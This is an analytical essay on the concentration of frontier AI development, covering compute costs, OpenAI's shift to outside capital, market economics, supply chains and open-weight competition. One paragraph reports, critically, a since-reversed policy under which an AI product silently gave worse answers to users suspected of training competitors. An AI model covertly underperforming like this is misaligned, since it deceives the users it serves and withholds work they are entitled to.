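# Is the concentration of AI in a few companies inevitable, and does it call for a collective response?

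## The argument and its terms

A small number of companies make the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Building these systems takes more computing power, money and specialised labour than one person could bring together. Some people conclude from this that a few companies will inevitably control advanced AI unless societies build, own or govern it collectively. Others reply that the companies compete hard with one another, that governments can restrain any of them, and that the danger is overstated.

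António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI must not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, said on a podcast that "basically six people" are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Both complaints are about who decides. The cost of computing power most directly affects who can build AI, which is a separate question, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from conflating the two.

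### Making a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters, and once training has set them, they are for practical purposes the model. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with what it should have been and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

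The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with smaller, more carefully chosen material and with reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It needs less computing power but a great deal of skilled labour. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

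The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Each operation is one FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which trained the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. A hundred thousand such chips would need 58 days if they were never idle. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer with just enough compute for a frontier run two years ago would need about 25 times as much now.

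Those numbers understate what a developer needs, because many trial runs come before the final one. Epoch AI's analysts think most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. Cost estimates differ partly for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives hundreds of millions of dollars for the resources to develop a leading system from scratch, while Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives an all-in cost in the billions.

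Running a finished model is called inference. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare training to laying a railway, because the developer pays for it once, before the first customer arrives, and inference then costs little per question. Newer "reasoning" models have reduced this contrast somewhat, since they work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power at every use. Still, a person who could never train a frontier model can query one for very little money.

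The developer decides whether people can also hold a copy. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes three arrangements. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others can reproduce it or study how it was made. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on servers their developers control, and customers send questions to them over the internet.

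### Who leads in December 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta own huge data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and several publish their models' weights.

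Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any public model on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists it at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Fable 5.2's lead is small, and Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it holds only at the model's most expensive setting. At the next setting down, Fable 5.2 ties with its closest rivals at 62.

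Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that it is about three months behind the public frontier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Published rankings therefore cover only the models that companies have chosen to release.

### Building, access and control

AI can be concentrated in three ways: only a few may be able to make frontier models, only a few may be able to use them, and only a few may decide how they are used. Konwinski asks almost the same questions (who gets access, who gets to build, who gets to decide), and the answers can differ.

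A free chatbot gives hundreds of millions of people access to AI without changing who builds or controls it. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a more extreme case, in which a developer makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all the economic benefit. Control can even become more concentrated while competition to build AI increases. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, observes that models are increasingly interchangeable for most tasks, so companies are turning to personal agents that send a user's emails, make bookings and buy things. An agent that knows someone's preferences and has access to their bank account, calendar and inbox is much harder to switch away from than a chatbot.

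Konwinski gives a small example of control over people who already had access. Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed a product to silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects more to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make than to the decision itself.

Open weights take some control away from the developer, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. They widen access less than the word "open" suggests. The files for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, total about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a configuration by the software nonprofit Mozilla that lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving the model. Most people who download it will therefore have to pay somebody else to run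 it.

### The argument in four steps

Put as strongly as its parts allow, the case for a collective response runs like this:

1. Building frontier AI takes resources that no individual has.
2. Only groups can gather those resources.
3. So advanced AI must be built collectively.
4. So individual responses to the concentration of AI are futile.

Konwinski comes close to making the first three steps of the argument. Konwinski writes that frontier training costs billions, that the universities behind many of the founding discoveries can no longer reach the frontier, and that the remedy is a "research commons" that pools public investment, philanthropic money and help from companies. But Konwinski concedes that such a commons would never match the budgets of the largest labs, and wants it to supplement them. The fourth step is absent from the essay.

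The opening premise holds for the work of building AI, but not for funding, ownership or command. A handful of people could pay for a training run. The three richest men in the world are worth around $1 trillion between them, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But no individual has the labour, chips and data centres, so a billionaire must set up an organisation to get them. One person can still own or command a lab that employs thousands of people.

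The subject also changes between the first step and the third, from "frontier" AI to "advanced" AI. The frontier moves, but a model that led the world last year is still advanced, and matching it today may cost far less than making it did. Goldstein and Salib build their case on this distinction. If they are right about the costs, the first step could stay true forever while many more groups, some quite small, build very capable systems.

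The larger problem is the word "collectively" in step 3. A company is a group of people pooling money and labour, so if the step means only that groups must do the building, Anthropic and OpenAI already satisfy it, and it gives no reason to prefer a ministry or a cooperative to a private firm. To support public ownership, the argument needs a further premise about legitimacy, for instance that those who control technology affecting everyone should be accountable to everyone. That premise may well be right, but the price of chips doesn't support it, because it would be just as right if training a model cost ten dollars.

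Step 4 is about governing AI rather than building it. Governing requires different resources: votes, laws, lawsuits, information, and employees' willingness to speak up or resign. For the conclusion to follow, its defenders need another premise. The most promising is that restraining AI companies is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting alone although all would be better off acting together. A lab that slows down by itself may lose its place to a rival. This is a serious argument, but it does not depend on steps 1 to 3, and the "individual" in it is now a company or a state rather than a person.

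The argument also does not establish that individual action is futile. An act that cannot solve a problem alone, such as a vote or a resignation, may still help solve it. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentration is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most people who are powerful now, but that secrecy, speed and biased AI advisers could weaken people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it. On that view, individual action matters most while coordination is still possible.

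### What "collective" and "inevitable" can mean

People who call for a collective response mean at least four different things. The least demanding is a company, which pools investors' money and leaves decisions to its owners and directors. Another is a network of volunteers who train one model together on their own computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the ordinary practice of spreading a training run over several data centres under one coordinator, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, the community provides the machines and no central body runs the process. Training frontier models this way may require more than volunteers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes paying contributors with part-ownership of the model, arguing that voluntary contributions alone cannot match centralised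 training.

A collective can also be a public institution, or several states acting together, that provides models, data or computing power and answers for them to citizens. This is public AI, and it overlaps with nationalisation when the state takes over existing companies. "Collective" may also refer to joint rules that bind every developer through law, treaty or agreement among the labs. Under such rules, the companies stay private and build separately, within shared limits. A volunteer network changes who builds AI but may do nothing about how people use it, while joint rules affect its use but may not change who builds it. Someone persuaded of the need for one therefore does not necessarily have a reason to want the other.

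"Inevitable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the technology itself determines the outcome. The political theorist Langdon Winner came close to this view in arguing that the mechanical tomato harvester embodied a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. Butterick stresses in *Extinction-level capitalism* that, for Winner, such effects come from a machine working well, but still depend on early decisions about whether to pursue the technology and how to design and arrange it. Similarly, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that more computing power yields more intelligence but denies that this determines who will hold it.

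The same essay contains a weaker sense of the word, in which concentration could be the "default path" that present incentives lead to if nobody intervenes. Konwinski agrees that the drift comes from incentives and not from anyone's design. Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* argues that capital needs may make centralised model-building a practical necessity, but that nothing compels people to store their personal data with the same companies.

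Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for concentration so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Analysts at 80,000 Hours think this outcome is avoidable but would be very hard to undo once reached. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, and a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Because extreme concentration would be so hard to reverse later, the fact that it isn't inevitable is a reason to act quickly rather than a reassurance.

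### Two replies

The sceptics have two independent answers. The first is that competition prevents lasting dominance. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve at lower total cost than two or more. They argue that the lead changes hands and that cheaper followers soon offer what only the leader could offer before. Von Thun doubts that this will last, since companies that already own search engines, phones and office software can use them to push their own agents. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow very fast, could also give one developer a permanent lead. Even if the sceptics are right about competition, their answer mainly concerns who can build AI and who has access to it. It does not meet the objection that too few people make the decisions, since that could still be true with five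 companies competing fiercely.

The other reply is that states can restrain any company, because companies need permits, electricity, courts and customers, and governments can withhold or regulate all of these. 80,000 Hours includes a version of this among the best arguments against its own position, saying that voters, civil society and the press will fight to keep the power they have and that ordinary regulation may prove enough. That depends on officials understanding what the labs are doing early enough to act, and on their having some leverage over developers in other countries. Stronger oversight of companies could also make it easier for the overseers to seize power themselves. And state restraint is already a collective response, in the sense of joint rules, so sceptics who rely on it can no longer claim that no collective response is needed. They still disagree with the other side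 about whether existing laws and institutions are adequate.

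## OpenAI's turn to outside capital, and the economics of scale

OpenAI was founded to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and is now one of the companies that people worry about. In December 2015 a group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced it as a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish, to share any patents with the world, and to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders also hoped that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in a statement that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy on OpenAI's website today omits the word "safely".

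The announcement put the funders' commitments at $1 billion, but much less money arrived. OpenAI (2024) reports that the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in total. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a far bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless".

### The founders' emails

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made the founders' correspondence public. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection during the lawsuit, in December 2024, with some passages blacked out. OpenAI had reason to pick emails that would embarrass Musk, so the selection is weak evidence about anyone's motives. It is better evidence about costs, because the founders agreed about those.

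Sutskever, the research director, estimated in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly rather than running many experiments at once. For years a large cluster of machines had helped only with running many experiments, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to make hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) work together on a single experiment, which let a lab run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster with which anyone could compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

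A month later Sutskever proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, but he saw reason to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. His estimate was far too low for the path OpenAI took. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 alone, and testimony from Brockman that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

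In the same email, Sutskever recommended that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new design from the chip company Cerebras. Less than two years after the founders promised to spread AI widely, one of them was proposing to keep the best chips from rivals. He argued that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year to have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The cost of computing forced the founders to seek outside capital only because they wanted to lead. A lab content to publish good research behind the frontier could have remained a charity funded by donations.

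They considered several ways to pay. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path in three stages: a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and a "government project", with question marks for the date. In September they negotiated with Musk over the for-profit. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold most of the shares. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the founders had wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create, and that Musk's terms would allow Musk to become a dictator himself. Nine minutes later Musk answered that discussions were over.

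Musk then suggested folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and refused to support a plan to sell a cryptocurrency. Brockman reported in January 2018 that some people he had spoken to would donate, but there was a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk left the board the next month. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

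### The for-profit arm

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

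These limits on investors lasted six years. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced them in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as to serve shareholders. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the change removed the profit caps and left every holder with ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit.

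The Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. But when the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI committed to having a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board within a year.

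OpenAI has since raised far more than the sums discussed in the 2017 emails. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and that Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. A round in March raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. It had originally hoped for at least $30 billion at a higher valuation. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. It has since delayed the listing.

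At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, and its grants for that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The courts have not decided whether OpenAI legally broke its founding promises. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Musk says he will appeal. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. OpenAI's funding history partly fits that argument. Each time it needed much more money, the people supplying it got better terms. Donors in 2015 expected no return, investors in 2019 accepted a cap on their returns, and shareholders since 2025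 have had no cap.

### What a frontier model costs

Labs rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the AI market by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. It also cites a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. If that trend has held, the compute for a frontier training run at the end of 2026 costs nearly $4 billion.

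OpenAI's spending provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it had about a million on average, its $16 billion bill comes to roughly $16,000 per chip per year. At that price, the 16,000 years of chip time behind Grok 4 would cost about $250 million if the chips ran at their full rated speed. But chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of rated speed the cost would be around $640 million. The trend from Gemini Ultra gives a similar figure for mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out.

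Even a $4 billion training run would use less than a tenth of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend on compute in 2026. The rest would go to experiments, other models and serving customers. A newcomer with only enough money for one training run could not afford the experiments needed to find out which run was worth doing.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives the share as "about two-thirds", up from around 60%, for the same companies and from the same collection of data. Rounding probably explains some of the difference, and the newsletter may use an earlier version of the figures. In both versions, the share rose by seven or eight percentage points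 in under two years, from an already high level.

Neither is a complete count. Epoch AI's data miss some chips, and the calculation converts different chips into H100 equivalents by their top rated speed, which can differ from how useful they are in practice.

The share of AI compute that frontier labs use is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but they also use chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and Google rents many to outside customers. If their frontier labs used half of their parent companies' chips, the five leading developers would have used less than half of the world's AI compute in total. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

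The world currently has enough chips to support more frontier labs than exist. But a new competitor would have to persuade one of the few companies that own those chips to rent them out, and some of these companies train frontier models themselves. The spare capacity may also shrink. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

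### Scale, scope and an invented example

Korinek and Vipra use economies of scale to explain why the market tends towards a few suppliers. Training a model is a fixed cost, the same for ten customers or a billion, while inference, or running the model, is a low variable cost that rises with use. The more customers a supplier has, the less it spends on training per customer.

AI also has large economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. One model can correct prose, plan a holiday, find mistakes in code and answer questions about health. Adapting it to a particular trade costs extra, but far less than training another model. A company that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the full cost of training from lawyers.

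Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model costs $3 billion and running it costs $2 per million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Customers want a billion units of a million tokens each. A single supplier spends $3 billion on training and $2 billion on running the model, or $5 per unit. If two suppliers serve the same customers, each has to train its own model, so total training spending doubles to $6 billion and the average cost rises to $8 per unit. In general, the average cost per unit is $2 plus the total training bill divided by the number of units.

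| Invented example: average cost per million tokens | One supplier | Two suppliers | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs $3 billion, demand is 1 billion units | $5.00 | $8.00 | $14.00 |
| Demand grows tenfold | $2.30 | $2.60 | $3.20 |
| Demand and training cost both grow tenfold | $5.00 | $8.00 | $14.00 |

One supplier is cheapest in every row, so by the textbook definition this market is always a natural monopoly. But the definition leaves out how much duplication costs. In the top row, having four suppliers instead of one adds $9 to the cost of every unit. After demand grows tenfold, it adds 90 cents, which customers might gladly pay for a choice of models and for price competition. This is one reason to treat the term "natural monopoly" carefully in the argument over AI, since it can be technically correct even when it matters very little.

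The same numbers show how many companies can survive. If customers will pay $10 per unit, the market in the top row can support two suppliers, because a third would push the average cost to $11. After demand grows tenfold, it can support 26 at that price. Once training costs also grow tenfold, it can again support only two.

### Why a bigger market may not let more companies in

The rise in training costs in the example was an assumption. The economist John Sutton explained why such costs might rise as the market grows. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in six countries, separates fixed costs that technology imposes from fixed costs that companies choose. A salt producer has to build a plant of a certain size, but a larger plant doesn't make the salt any better. As demand for salt grows, there is room for more plants and more owners.

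The outcome is different where companies can make their products more attractive by spending on, for example, research or advertising. A larger market increases the reward for outspending rivals, who have to match the leader or lose customers. Fixed spending therefore rises along with sales, and newcomers must spend more to compete. The largest companies keep a substantial share however big the market becomes. Sutton predicts a minimum level of concentration, not a monopoly.

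Frontier AI looks much more like an industry where companies compete through advertising and research than like the salt industry. Labs choose to spend more on training runs because the extra compute gives them a better model, which they hope will win customers. Korinek and Vipra don't use Sutton's theory, but they describe two opposing effects of this spending. Rising investment reduces the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. In 2024 they could not tell whether investment or the market would grow faster.

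Sutton's result depends on customers caring a great deal about quality. If a cheap model is good enough for most of them, a lab can spend another $10 billion and gain few sales. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23% a year earlier. That suggests there are two markets, one at the frontier, where the spending race continues, and one behind it, where many more suppliers can make money. Frontier development could then stay concentrated while access to AI became quite competitive.

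### Tipping and the data flywheel

A market with room for four suppliers may also end up with one. Korinek and Vipra call this market tipping, with the history of internet platforms in mind. Many companies enter a young market and lose money for years, each hoping to survive. When the losses become unbearable, most close or sell, and one or two winners raise prices. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* applies this logic to the summer of 2026, when AI companies offered discounts of up to 75%. Such discounts make sense if a company expects to dominate later.

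Only some of the forces that helped concentrate platform markets in a few companies apply to AI. Economies of scale and scope do, as does inertia, since people tend to keep using the service they know. Network effects are much weaker. People join a social network because their friends are already on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly when a stranger signs up. Korinek and Vipra add a feedback loop that could end in an intelligence explosion. The lab with the best internal model can build its next one faster, and its lead grows if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

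User data may have a similar effect, sometimes called the data flywheel. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model it mathematically in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. A better AI model attracts more users, their use produces feedback that rivals cannot see, and the developer uses that feedback to improve the model. The effect is weakened as old data lose value with changes in tasks, tastes and technology.

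The outcome depends on whether a company learns from its users faster than its data goes stale. Zhang and Zhang find that when learning outpaces decay by enough, equal competition becomes unstable and the market moves to a single winner, even if no company sells below cost to ruin a rival and nothing stops newcomers from entering. In a much simpler example with invented rates, if a lead in data attracts enough new use to widen it by 30% a year while 50% of it goes stale, the lead shrinks by a fifth each year and rivals catch up. If the rates are reversed, the lead grows by a fifth each year, and a small chance advantage at the start can decide the whole market.

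Zhang and Zhang also argue that a leader that stops investing soon loses its lead, because customers compare models and each company's improvement lowers the value of its rivals' existing models. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

Their model shows how monopoly could arise but gives little reason to think that AI has crossed the threshold. They tested it with simulations that have the same mechanisms as its equations, so the results cannot show whether real companies learn from users that fast. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data are the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that laggards can benefit more from extra data than leaders if each batch adds less than the one before.

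Events after GPT-4's release support their doubts. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI had a clear technical lead with GPT-4 and most of the customers. A year later, 14 companies had made models that scored higher than the original GPT-4, even though OpenAI still had far more users. If feedback from users had been decisive, OpenAI's lead should have widened.

### Companies at several levels of the supply chain

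Many companies can make AI models and still depend on a few suppliers. *The AI supply chain* (2025), by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, identifies five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, general-purpose models and applications. It finds that the big technology companies are active in several layers and can use strength in one to gain an advantage in another.

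Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, owns the data centres that hold them, trains its models partly on material from services such as YouTube, and builds the finished models into Gmail and its search engine. This can be good for customers because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, they don't pay a separate profit margin at each stage when one company does several jobs. A single company can also coordinate specialised equipment that independent companies might be afraid to build for one another. But a company that supplies its own competitors can charge them more, serve them last or cut them off.

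OpenAI was exposed to that danger for years. Microsoft was its main investor and exclusive cloud provider, and was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI now also buys computing power from Oracle, Google, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Even so, it told prospective investors in 2026 that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure.

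OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft by adding suppliers, but it still depends on the big cloud companies as a group. Amazon and Nvidia sell to OpenAI and have also invested in it. Anthropic rents one whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Bloomberg Opinion argues that power is moving to the big cloud companies, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon can make money whichever model a customer prefers, while OpenAI and Anthropic need customers to choose theirs.

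Large companies can also absorb a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra mention similar deals between Amazon and Adept, and between Google and Character.ai. They think the rising cost of frontier models helped persuade these smaller companies to give up.

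### What a bust would do

All these forces could act suddenly if investors lost confidence. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how American railways consolidated after a financial panic in 1873. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track.

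The invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose demand turns out to be half what everyone expected. The average cost with two suppliers rises from $8 to $14, while a single supplier can still serve the market at $8. If customers won't pay more than $10, one of the two has to leave the market, and the other can buy its data centres and trained models for much less than they cost to make.

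Investors were already nervous in November 2026. Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscaler shares had fallen 27% from their peak, though he did not claim to know whether this was the turning point. The fall also complicates Wheeler's prediction, because the likeliest buyers of failed AI companies would be in trouble themselves. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending now takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction boom. But these hyperscalers have large businesses outside AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic lack, so they would probably outlast the labs that rent from them.

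Some commentators think a bust would help spread AI. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* notes that telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre during the dot-com boom, and that the surplus later made internet access cheap. Idle data centres could likewise be used for drug discovery or climate models. Princeton CITP's analysis, however, finds that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are absent this time, though it says open-weight models could outlast the companies that paid for them.

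Much would depend on who got the abandoned equipment. A bankrupt data centre could strengthen a hyperscaler or provide researchers with publicly funded computing. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that the US Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. Governments would have more influence over the outcome if they prepared before the crash.

### What cost leaves undecided

Few organisations build frontier models because training has a high fixed cost, and because of the spending race, growth in the market may not add many more. These factors do little to predict which organisations they will be. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google,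 without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did change dramatically, but it also bet on language models earlier than Google did, and Google was unprepared for their success.

Latecomers have also entered the market. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disliked OpenAI's commercial direction. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models in the world. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone prepared to spend enough could still enter. Very few people can spend that much, but knowing who they are is not enough to predict who will try or succeed.

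Cost determines even less about who controls a company. In 2017 and 2018 the founders discussed raising billions of dollars through a company under Musk's control, a merger with Tesla or a business answerable to a charity. Each plan would have put different people in charge. Today the Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the shares but appoints all of OpenAI's directors, while Microsoft's investment gives it no right to appoint any.

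The need for money still shapes control, because people who supply it can bargain, and so can employees whose shares depend on it. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A public laboratory, or a network of volunteers pooling their home computers, would also need enormous computing power, and its members would have to decide who could dismiss its leaders and what would happen if the staff refused to accept the dismissal.

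## Open-weight rivals and the claim that competition is enough

A company that cannot afford to lead can still follow a few months behind, and some followers give their models away. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with roots in quantitative trading, showed how much such a follower could unsettle the leaders. In late December 2024 it published a model close to the best in the world, and within weeks it added R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. A commentary in Fortune (2025) put the training cost at about one-fiftieth that of earlier models and declared that the race for AI supremacy was over, "at least for now", and that the United States had not won it.

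That verdict was premature, but open-weight models had been gaining for some time. SemiAnalysis compared leading open and closed models on four benchmarks, scaling each era's best result to 100. In the first comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9. By December 2024, the averages were 95.5 for GPT-4o and 94.1 for DeepSeek's V3.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The company calls it the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The model contains 896 "expert" networks but uses only 16 for any one request, so each answer takes much less computation than the model's total size suggests.

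Moonshot then gave the same model more post-training to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It opened the model to customers on October 23 and released the weights on November 4. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. It scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

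### Measuring the gap

Kimi soon lost second place, but how far it has fallen is hard to measure in points on the Artificial Analysis index. The later listing in Tom's Hardware gives Kimi 47 points, 18 fewer than Fable 5.2, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap to the top closed models at 11 or 12 points. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, which probably explains why Kimi's own score dropped.

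Raschka avoids this problem by measuring the lag in days on a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons across years. An open model's lag is the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

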